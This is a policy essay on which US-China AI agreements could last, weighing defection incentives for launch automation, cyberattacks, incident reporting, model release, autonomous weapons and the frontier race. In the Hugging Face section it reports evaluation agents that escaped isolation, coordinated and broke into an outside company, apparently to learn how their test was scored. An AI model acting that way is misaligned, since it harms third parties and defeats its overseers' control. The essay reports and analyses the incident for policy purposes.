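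Governments sometimes leave an agreement when the weapon it bans becomes more useful. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against North Korean and Iranian missiles. Countries that joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines made a real sacrifice, removing or destroying more than 53 million of them by 2022. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, which has a long border with Russia, has since left.

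### From Moscow to Beijing

Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the success of Cold War arms control to there being only two great powers. Later, third countries made some of the agreements less attractive. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, but China was free to build them. Moscow complained about this, and American strategists worried about the Chinese missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations.

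This problem should be smaller for launch authority. A missile defense may be worth having against North Korea whatever Moscow does, but an automated launch system would add little, because North Korea's small arsenal doesn't threaten America's ability to retaliate. China, though, has to plan for India and Russia as well as the United States.

China's record is hard to use as evidence. It took no part in negotiating the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention, and joined them only between 1983 and 1991. Unlike the Soviet Union, it has no decades-long history of bilateral limits, violations and complaints. Historians struggle to judge Soviet motives because few documents are available, and Chinese nuclear decisions are at least as secret.

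The United States and China don't need friendly relations or equal forces to reach an agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that American and Soviet officials reached the 1987 missile treaty after years of tense relations. Soviet leaders once feared that letting foreigners see their military sites would weaken the government's authority at home, but by the mid-1980s they were willing to accept much more intrusive inspections. Chinese leaders might also come to accept such inspections, though the Soviet change took decades and a new leadership.

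The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea has the closest Chinese counterpart. In 1998 the American and Chinese militaries set up regular talks on safety at sea. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Soviet officers kept attending the yearly meetings under their agreement through the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s, but Beijing called off its maritime talks in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House had visited Taiwan. The talks have since resumed. A rule on AI in early warning would need similar meetings, because officers would have to keep telling each other what their software does as it changes.

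## Which other AI agreements offer little gain from defection?

An automated launch system endangers the state that owns it, and few of the other things that rivals agree to give up do that. Another AI agreement could last for the same reason if breaking it also brought little benefit or did the cheater serious harm. Five questions show how closely a proposal resembles the limit on launch authority:

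1. How large is the gain from defection?
2. Does the defector harm itself?
3. How large is the exposure of a state that complies?
4. Can the other side see a breach?
5. Can the agreement separate the forbidden use from useful ones?

The harm a state does to itself by cheating reduces its net gain, but it gets a separate question because it discourages cheating even when nobody is watching. A state that would be badly hurt by a rival's cheating will want more evidence that the rival is complying. It also matters whether the banned uses can be separated from useful ones, because a rule that restricts useful work makes cheating more rewarding and gives the cheater an innocent explanation. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, since a large enough gain from cheating can outweigh reassuring answers to the other four questions.

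### A human order before a cyberattack on nuclear command

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both were members of the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University.

Sisson argued that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that she worried an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposed explicit red lines: AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and the two countries should also protect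 energy, finance and healthcare.

In an earlier exchange in the same dialogue, Sisson proposed a way to rank the possible causes of a crisis involving military AI, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official and one of three other participants who replied, suggested the stricter idea that each side promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's NC3 at all.

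Kahl's pledge would require states to give up much more than Sisson's rule would. A military that might have to fight a nuclear-armed rival has reason to want a way to disrupt that rival's orders, and AI could help it find one. Sisson's rule would still allow the attack, and the use of AI in it, as long as a person gave the order. A state that broke her rule would gain little more than speed. That speed would matter little because attackers often need months to get into a well-defended network, and whether to use that access against a nuclear power is a political decision that nobody should need to make in seconds.

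Letting AI make that decision would also endanger the attacker, since a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might think a nuclear strike was coming. Suppose a system with this freedom had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an attack nobody had ordered, and one such attack in twenty led to nuclear war. If the loss from a war is 1,000,000, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss would be 5 a year, compared with 100 for an automated launch system with the same accident rate. A general who valued the extra speed at 10 would therefore want to break Sisson's rule but not to automate launch. The case for her rule depends more on speed being worth little than the case against automated launch does.

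Speed matters most in defense. Intrusions run by AI can move faster than human defenders, so a military may want software that immediately strikes back at the computers behind an attack. Jiang described a scenario in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Waiting for a human order would slow the defender down, but the rule could require an order only before entering the rival's nuclear networks, which few intrusions would call for. A country could still automate defense inside its own networks, where software could disconnect machines and block traffic without waiting for anyone.

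Defining those networks is harder. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the earlier exchange, pointed out that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An AI system trying to cut off Chinese warships could therefore damage nuclear communications by accident. Beijing could prevent this by listing the links that matter, but that would give the Pentagon a list of targets. The two sides could instead require a human order for attacks on broad categories, such as all military communications satellites. That would keep the important links secret, but it would slow conventional operations and make the rule more tempting to break.

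Adding power grids, banks and hospitals to the list of protected targets raises a similar problem. Militaries plan to attack some infrastructure in wartime, and a long list would cover many situations in which a commander wanted to act quickly, so a rule limited to nuclear command would be easier to keep.

The victim of an attack might eventually learn who was behind it, but would have almost no way of finding out whether a human had given the order. Under the rule, though, a government could no longer deny responsibility by saying "our AI did it by itself" without admitting that it had broken the agreement. That would give each side a reason to keep its systems under control even if nobody could inspect them.

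### Telling the other side about an accident

An agreement to report AI incidents requires states to act, so a state defects by keeping quiet. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for such reports. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the channel in nearly the same words but don't define an incident. In November, Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency.

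China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest, argues that a channel for incidents in military command systems would be "self-enforcing" because both countries are vulnerable. This is plausible for some incidents. Suppose an American AI system accidentally breaks into a Chinese network, and there is a 10 percent chance that China will retaliate and do 100 units of harm to the United States. If a prompt explanation lowers that chance to 4 percent, it reduces the expected harm by 6 units, so the United States should send one unless admitting the mistake would do more harm than that.

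If the accident stays inside an American laboratory, China has nothing to retaliate against. Reporting it would only embarrass the company and show Beijing a weakness, so a selfish government would do better to stay silent. The essay's argument therefore applies mainly to accidents that the other side is likely to notice. Yet China might learn the most from reports of hidden accidents, because its own laboratories could be about to make the same mistakes.

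The record of US-China hotlines is the main reason for doubt. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. China Focus says the channel would need only one empowered official on each side, but Freeman finds that Chinese officials lack that freedom.

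However, a notice can be useful even if nobody answers it. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) partly models its proposal on the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, which carried written messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft on radar could then know why they were there, whether or not Moscow replied. A US-China hotline is therefore more promising for American incidents that China might misread than for Chinese ones, since the delays Freeman describes would also hold up Beijing's own messages.

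A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident. The receiver would need details it could check, such as which computers were involved and when the activity would stop. If the attack ended when the sender said it would, that would be some evidence of honesty, though a deliberate attacker could arrange that too. Several years of honest reports about smaller accidents would probably do more to make a report of a serious one believable.

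A hotline message could be fake, since AI can now imitate a voice or an official's writing. Kahl wants both governments to promise never to simulate each other's communications and to agree on ways to confirm that a message is real. Neither side would gain much by breaking this promise, because a country that forged messages on the hotline would ruin it for itself.

### What could Washington have told Beijing about Hugging Face?

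A breach in July 2026 shows what such a notice might have contained. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

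METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

On 16 July, the United States could have notified China of little more than a break-in at Hugging Face. Even that might have interested China, since Chinese developers publish models there and would want to know whether anyone had altered them. By 20 July, the United States could have added that the attackers were probably an American company's AI agents, that no government had ordered the attack and that the company was trying to contain them. It could have left out how the agents escaped and which flaws they used. The lessons about isolating agents came five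 weeks later.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the explanation would have arrived a week after the attack ended, far too late for the crises Jiang describes, in which a government has minutes to respond. The American government would therefore have to send a first notice before anyone knew the cause, and might say only that it had not ordered the activity and was investigating. Even this would require officials to ask every agency that could have ordered it.

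A rule between the two countries would also be of little use without a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents to their government quickly. OpenAI eventually published its findings, so with a private notice Beijing would have learned of the incident only a few weeks before the public did. An incident that a company or government wanted to hide would be a better test of the channel, and the Hugging Face case can't show how either side would behave in that situation.

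The breach also suggests that a state could break Sisson's rule about cyberattacks without meaning to. The agents attacked a company that, as far as is known, nobody had told them to attack. A state's agents could likewise attack the other side's nuclear networks without orders, unless its commanders made sure that the agents could not reach those networks.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings to support the channel. Officials would define what counts as an incident, share routine information, agree on how to send notices, and review each incident afterwards. They model the meetings on the US-China talks on safety at sea, although Beijing has suspended those talks before over Taiwan. Engineers and company staff would attend as well as diplomats, which should help each side write notices the other can understand.

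Washington would also have to decide who receives the messages, because a warning that took six hours to reach the right office would be of little use. China's foreign ministry has made its arms-control department responsible for AI, while American responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### Keeping dangerous help from non-state groups

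Terrorists and criminals could target both the United States and China. Kahl argues that the two countries share an interest in preventing such groups from using AI to develop biological weapons or devastating cyber weapons. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) imagine someone adapting a language model to biochemistry, inventing a new pathogen and releasing it. A contagious disease could spread to both countries wherever it started.

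Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts on 12 possible topics for the official AI talks. Seven of the experts were former officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated how feasible progress was on each topic and how much it would reduce serious risks. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the topics near the top included biosecurity controls, non-state groups, renewed talks on nuclear risk, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models.

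The former officials were less hopeful about feasibility on its own. They rated only two topics above 50 percent: nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Thirteen people, whom Kimmel found mostly through personal contacts, can't settle the question. Still, the people with the most experience of Chinese negotiators expected difficulties even where interests seem to match.

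One difficulty is commercial. A useful agreement would probably require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities and, if it failed, withhold it or add safeguards. This would be hardest on companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models are cheap and easy to adapt, so a company can win customers around the world by releasing a good one. But after the release, users can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the model.

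How tempting it is to cheat depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose releasing a certain model is worth 5 to the country that developed it but causes an expected loss of 4 in each country through terrorism. A country that released such a model alone would gain 1. If both countries did so, each would gain 5 from its own release and lose 8 from the two releases together, for a net loss of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected loss were 6 instead of 4, a country would lose 1 by releasing its model even if the other held back, so neither government would want to cheat.

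An agreement covering only the most dangerous models could last without much enforcement, while the parties would be constantly tempted to break one that also covered borderline cases. But a company has a stronger incentive to release a dangerous model than its government has to allow it, because the company earns most of the money and bears only a small part of the harm if someone uses the model to start an epidemic. Each government would therefore have to control its own developers, and safety practices in China are uneven. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia, an organization that studies Chinese AI safety, in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

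*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, makes the strongest case against formal limits. It argues that they hold back whoever obeys them and help whoever cheats, and cites the Soviet biological weapons program as a warning. Its other example is the 1922 naval treaty, which limited battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty system and then built without limits, while the other navies had spent years planning around the rules. American companies might likewise hold back their models while Chinese competitors took their customers.

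Both comparisons are weaker for open-weight models. Soviet scientists could hide a laboratory, but American researchers could download a Chinese model and test it the day it was released. The United States also wouldn't need years to recover if China left the agreement, because American companies could release models they had already trained. R Street's objection is stronger for a model that a state keeps to itself, but such a model would also be harder for terrorists to get.

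Testing for dangerous abilities would sometimes produce disputes. A model that explains how a virus evades the immune system may help a vaccine laboratory as well as a terrorist, and one that finds a weakness in software may help the owner fix it or a criminal exploit it. The two sides might agree on a short list of biological tasks that no public model should help with. Agreeing on cybersecurity would be harder because both governments want to be able to find and exploit software weaknesses themselves.

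In 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule against helping criminal hackers could fail too if it depended on what a government knew. If the rule instead covered what a released model can do, both sides could at least test the model.

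Repairing open-source software avoids much of this argument. Companies and government offices in both countries run the same programs, so a fix by an American team also protects Chinese users. Brundage and Werner recommend that Washington pay for such repairs on a large scale. Intelligence agencies keep some weaknesses secret so that they can use them, and neither country would give up its best ones. But each could hold back a few and repair the rest, which would still make criminals' work harder.

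A US-China agreement could for now cover most of the important AI developers, though not everyone who can build a dangerous model. China Focus counts roughly two dozen organizations at the frontier in the two countries, but others will be able to copy today's models later. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment notes that some of the most useful protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be global, though he thinks Washington and Beijing must lay the foundation. The main benefit of a two-country agreement might therefore be that it gives governments time to put those protections in place.

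### Research that rivals can share

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less often.

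A government that shared safety research could lose in four ways. The work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues looked for these dangers in four kinds of research. The table summarizes their reasoning, which rests on expert judgment, not experiments.

| Research | What a rival could gain | What the two sides could share more safely |
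|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Details of chips and data-center security; a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Openly published methods that confirm only what a state has already declared |
| Protocols and best practices | Little, though it might push for standards that favor its own companies | Definitions, reporting rules and general safety frameworks |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power for harmful projects; a chance to plant hidden access | Software for running safety tests |
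| Evaluation methods | Ways to get more out of its models; knowledge of defenses against cyberattacks | Tests for false or biased answers; ways to make tests more reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. They don't rule out the other two areas, but those need more care. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. An evaluator might use that instruction to test the limits of a model's abilities, but a rival could use it to improve its products.

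Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices from the official dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That exchange could raise this problem. Officials could safely compare when a company should test, who should see the results and what should stop a release. The prompts and tools that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities are much more sensitive, because they could help someone build or use a dangerous model.

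Critics can reply that safety and usefulness are too closely connected to separate, and Brundage and Werner agree that the two are "deeply intertwined". A method that kept AI agents within their instructions would make a Chinese military agent more reliable, and so more useful in war. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much better products.

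This is a good reason to choose topics carefully, but it applies to some more than others. A common definition of an AI incident wouldn't improve either country's missiles. Better control of AI agents would have military value, but it would also make a rival less likely to attack by accident. The United States accepted a similar tradeoff when it helped the Soviet Union with devices to prevent unauthorized nuclear use. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing other weapons secrets. Washington would have to check whether that is true of each method it considers sharing, and for agent control it may often not be.

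The safest topics could also be the least useful. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each area. Still, agreeing on definitions would help with the proposals above. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an incident, along with rules on how serious it must be and who should receive the details. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found that they needed separate American and Chinese glossaries to understand each other, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Research on marking AI-generated text and sound could help the two governments recognize a forged hotline message.

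A state could break an agreement on shared research by taking the results and contributing nothing. The other side would notice fairly soon and could stop contributing, and would have lost little if the work was public. Hiding a flaw in a verification tool would be a more serious breach, because the flaw might let a state cheat on a later agreement. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this riskier but would not rule it out.

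### How the proposals compare

Automated launch offers a defector a tiny gain at great danger to itself, and none of the four proposals matches it on both counts. Notifying the other side of incidents it will see and researching protocols are the easiest to start with because a broken promise would do the other side little harm. Requiring a human order before cyberattacks on NC3 would protect against a much worse outcome, but both governments would have to accept the requirement with almost no evidence of compliance. The entries are judgments about the narrow version of each agreement.

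| What would count as defection | Gain from defection | Harm to the defector | Exposure of the other side | Can the other side see it? | Can a rule separate it from useful work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on launch | Negative or small | Very large | Very large | Hardly | Mostly |
| Letting AI start a cyberattack on NC3 | Small, if human-ordered attacks remain allowed | Large | Very large | Perhaps the attack, but not who started it | Partly; nuclear and conventional forces share networks |
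| Hiding an AI incident | Small if the rival would notice the incident, larger if not | Large in a crisis, otherwise little | Moderate | Only if the incident spreads or leaks | Yes, once both sides define an incident |
| Releasing a model that helps terrorists | Small for the most dangerous models, larger for borderline ones | Moderate to large | Large | Yes, by testing the model | Partly in biology, poorly in cybersecurity |
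| Exploiting shared safety research | Small for protocols, larger for evaluation methods | Little | Small if the topic is well chosen | Free riding yes, hidden flaws sometimes | Yes for protocols, poorly for agent control |

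## Which AI agreements leave large gains from defection?

A government that secretly broke a promise not to use AI to find its rival's nuclear submarines would gain a military advantage and face little direct danger from its own software. Much the same is true of weapons that choose their own targets. For the most advanced AI models, the gain from defecting depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of what it builds.

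### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Lin worries that AI combined with better sensors could locate missile submarines, which might tempt a government to try a disarming first strike. He was mainly concerned with this danger when he called limits on AI unverifiable and added that each side would have to give up capabilities it might find useful. Software that detects missile submarines in ocean noise can also detect submarines that carry only torpedoes, and any navy would want that ability in a conventional war.

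Suppose a tracking system is worth 20 a year to a country that alone has one, leaves the country it tracks worse off by 30, and leaves both worse off by 10 if both have one. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a large temptation to cheat. If detected cheating ended the agreement for good, a patient government (δ = 0.9) would lose 90 in later years, so deterring it would take a 22 percent chance of detection each year. The earlier example of an automated launch system, with its small temptation, needed only about 4 percent.

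The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time, without ever having tested the whole plan. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would destroy them all only 37 percent of the time. At 95 percent per target, it would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The defender can also add decoys and move its forces at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to a colleague.

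The gain from cheating may therefore be smaller than governments believe, but they will act on what they believe. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack. A country that no longer trusted its submarines might adopt launch on warning, or decide that an automated launch system was worth the risk. Fearon proposes making second-strike forces harder to destroy, which a country can do without anyone else's consent. But this costs money, and the new missiles may frighten the other side.

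### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to check a target. A swarm of drones that found 1,200 targets an hour would then need ten people to approve them, which a rich army can easily afford. A rule requiring human approval would put the army at a much greater disadvantage when the enemy jams its radio links, because a drone that has to wait for an answer then can't attack at all. An army would therefore have the most reason to break the rule in the middle of a war it was losing.

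A faulty drone might kill civilians or its own side's soldiers, but it would not normally start a nuclear war, so the danger to its owner discourages cheating much less than it does in nuclear command and control. A country that complied could also lose territory. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favor defenders on balance, since attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. He also argues that no battlefield advantage would make it safe to conquer a nuclear-armed state, but neither argument would reassure a general who had to defend Taiwan next year.

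A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to write without covering uses that nobody wants to give up. Warships, for example, carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would often be too slow. Violations would also be hard to detect. A remotely piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous, and its wreckage would not show whether anyone had approved its last attack.

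Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian machines even harder to tell apart. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they predict that militaries could convert civilian drones in hours instead of months, and that a crewless cargo ship with hidden missiles would look like any other cargo ship. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to have distinct hardware or other markers. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

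The markers could make later limits easier to check, though they would not themselves limit any weapon. However, a military gains from making its weapons look harmless. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields, which would have been much harder if an inspector could have recognized them. A cartel might therefore work for the weapons its members export or display in peacetime but fail for the ones they would rely on in a surprise attack.

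A narrow rule has better prospects. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the victim might think a nuclear attack was coming. Requiring a human order before such an attack would take little time and would protect the attacker from a war it had not intended. This rule resembles Sisson's proposal for cyberattacks on nuclear command, and it would not restrict most drones.

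### Is the race for the most advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

A limit on the most advanced AI would restrain work that both governments expect to make their countries richer and stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any such agreement would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash also thinks the race cannot stop. He argues from the premises of people who worry about AI safety, though he does not share their fears. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked, but as Ash describes these people's view, building advanced AI is the same act as using it. If so, he argues, a country that kept to the agreement would have nothing to retaliate with.

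*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies that a winner who loses control of the system also loses. Suppose that nothing happens if both countries hold back. A country that wins the race gains a prize W if it keeps control. With probability p it loses control, and both countries suffer a loss L. A country that races while the other holds back can then expect, on average:

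(1 − p)W − pL

Racing alone beats joint restraint if this is more than zero, which means that:

p < W/(W + L)

With W = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 0.5 by defecting, while one that puts it at 20 percent expects to lose 1. Two governments could therefore have opposite incentives even if they read the same research and have the same values.

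The threshold assumes that the other side is holding back. To cover the other cases, the essay assumes that losing to a rival's controllable AI costs as much as winning brings, and that each country has an even chance if both race. The payoffs are then:

| Believed risk of losing control | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.90 | −0.09 | −1.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
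| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game |

In every row, a country whose rival is racing does better to race too. Even a government that fears a 20 percent risk should hold back only if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will. In general, the confidence it needs is:

(1 − p)W/(pL)

At 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be 90 percent sure.

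The essay is right that Ash's fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The type of game depends on whether a government prefers racing alone to joint restraint, and the government does not lose to its rival in either case. But the fear makes an agreement harder to keep. If the harm from losing the race were 5 instead of 1, the government that fears a 20 percent risk would need to be 71 percent sure that its rival would hold back, up from 44 percent.

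An agreement is also harder to keep when the two governments disagree about the risk. If Washington puts the risk at 5 percent and Beijing puts it at 20 percent, Beijing would prefer joint restraint, but Washington would gain by breaking it. If Beijing knows this, it will race too. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome. It also has a reason to sound more worried than it is, so speeches about the dangers of AI are weak evidence of what a government would do.

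### How large is the prize?

The 10 percent threshold assumes that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is close to Ash's claim that restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50 percent. Some people would value winning even more. A reader of the essay suggested that a leader might hope AI would cure aging, and so see the race as a choice between dying and living more or less forever.

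Fearon gives a reason to put a lower value on having the best AI. He expects nuclear weapons to go on protecting any country whose forces can survive a first strike, so the country with the best AI still couldn't safely invade China or force it to give up anything vital. If that reduced W to 0.3 and L stayed at 9, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. A secure second strike would then make restraint easier in AI as well as in automating launch.

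The model also assumes that only the winner's system can escape control. If the loser's system can escape too, and each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one escapes is 36 percent. The average result of a joint race then falls to −3.24, which is worse than the −2.60 from holding back alone, so a government would do best to hold back regardless of what its rival did. With these values of W and L, this is true whenever the risk from each system is above about 11 percent.

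Competition might raise the risk. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If the risk is 5 percent when one country races alone and 20 percent when both race, racing alone still has a payoff of 0.5, but racing together (−1.80) is now worse than holding back while the other races (−1.40). This is a game of chicken, in which each country wants the other to give way.

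Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a slower race could be more dangerous because countries would spend longer not knowing how far their rivals have come and may misjudge them. A limit could prolong that uncertainty. But her argument is about governments misjudging each other, and a faster race would not help a developer keep control of its system. A limit with good monitoring would also reduce the uncertainty she fears.

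Finally, the model has only one round. If the prize is as decisive as Aschenbrenner thinks, a cheater could not be punished later, as it could be in an ordinary repeated agreement. To deter cheating, the other side would have to be able to notice it before it succeeded and start racing too. If the other side could then catch up completely, a government that put the risk at 5 percent would comply only if it saw at least a 53 percent chance of being caught in time, and one that put the risk at 1 percent would comply only if it saw at least a 91 percent chance. A government that put the risk at 20 percent would not need deterring, though it would still want evidence that its rival was holding back.

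### Counting chips

Such high detection rates would be unachievable for NC3, but large AI projects are easier to detect because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers a system in which built-in mechanisms record how developers use the chips, and inspectors check that nobody has removed or altered those mechanisms.

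| | NC3 | Large-scale AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Any route to a launch that avoids people | Large groups of chips and what they are computing |
| What they might reveal | How to cut leaders off from their missiles | Trade secrets and sensitive data, unless the method hides them |
| How quickly a state could cheat after a visit | Minutes, by changing software | Months, if it needs a new data center |
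| How much detection is needed | Little, if automation brings little gain | A lot, if the government thinks losing control is unlikely |

Baker compares the likely objections with those that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite it. Hidden data centers would pose the same problem for verifying an AI agreement.

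Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the work done on them, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could expand quickly. In 2023 the inspection methods still required research. Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. If better algorithms doubled what developers could do with each chip every year, then after five years a training run at the limit would match one that had initially needed 32 times as much computing power.

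Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control entirely. They expect China to cheat and American institutions to comply, and they argue that inspectors can't usefully count computing time, engineers or a model's weights. The same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They also cite gaps in existing chip controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

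Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent. But this policy, like a treaty, depends on knowing where the chips go, and they admit that nobody polices these controls rigorously enough. The smuggling cases are therefore a problem for both an export ban and a treaty, and better tracking would help enforce either. Their objection to counting computing time is more serious, because an export ban only has to keep chips out of China, while a treaty would also have to establish what each side does with the chips it has.

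### What would an agreement aim for, and when would it end?

A July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), examines how countries would decide that a limit was no longer necessary. In its scenario, China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, and some countries outside the agreement can also build such systems, but have much less ability to do so.

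Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for a violation would be a damaged reputation. Reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI keep trading, and he is not certain they would. A government that expected a decisive victory could therefore decide that winning was worth the loss of its reputation.

Ideally the limit would end when developers could build more powerful AI safely, but governments might fear different things. One might worry about a system that escapes control, another about engineered pandemics, military AI or mass unemployment. Finke found that none of the major treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved. Most mainly provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

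Measuring safety by the absence of accidents would be unreliable. Systems under the cap might behave well and reveal little about larger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it overrule them. Finke's answer is to postpone the question:

1. The limit takes effect at once and lasts five years.
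2. During that time, a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing it. They have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
3. If the members can't agree on the conditions, they either extend the limit by two years or end it.
4. A member can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Because the limit has an end date, developers who expect it to lapse can prepare for a burst of activity afterwards, and anyone who cheats in the final months has little future cooperation to lose. The possible extension reduces these problems only if governments think it is likely.

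Finke chose a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement because the fastest construction of a major data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, the members would have time to respond. The notice period is fairly short compared with those in other international agreements. Without outside competitors, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

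The notice period also makes open withdrawal unattractive, even to a government that puts the risk at 1 percent. A country that withdraws openly gives its rival time to start racing too, so it should expect a joint race, which is worse than restraint in every row of the table. A government that wanted to leave would do better to start racing in secret and give notice late, which is why the clause needs good verification.

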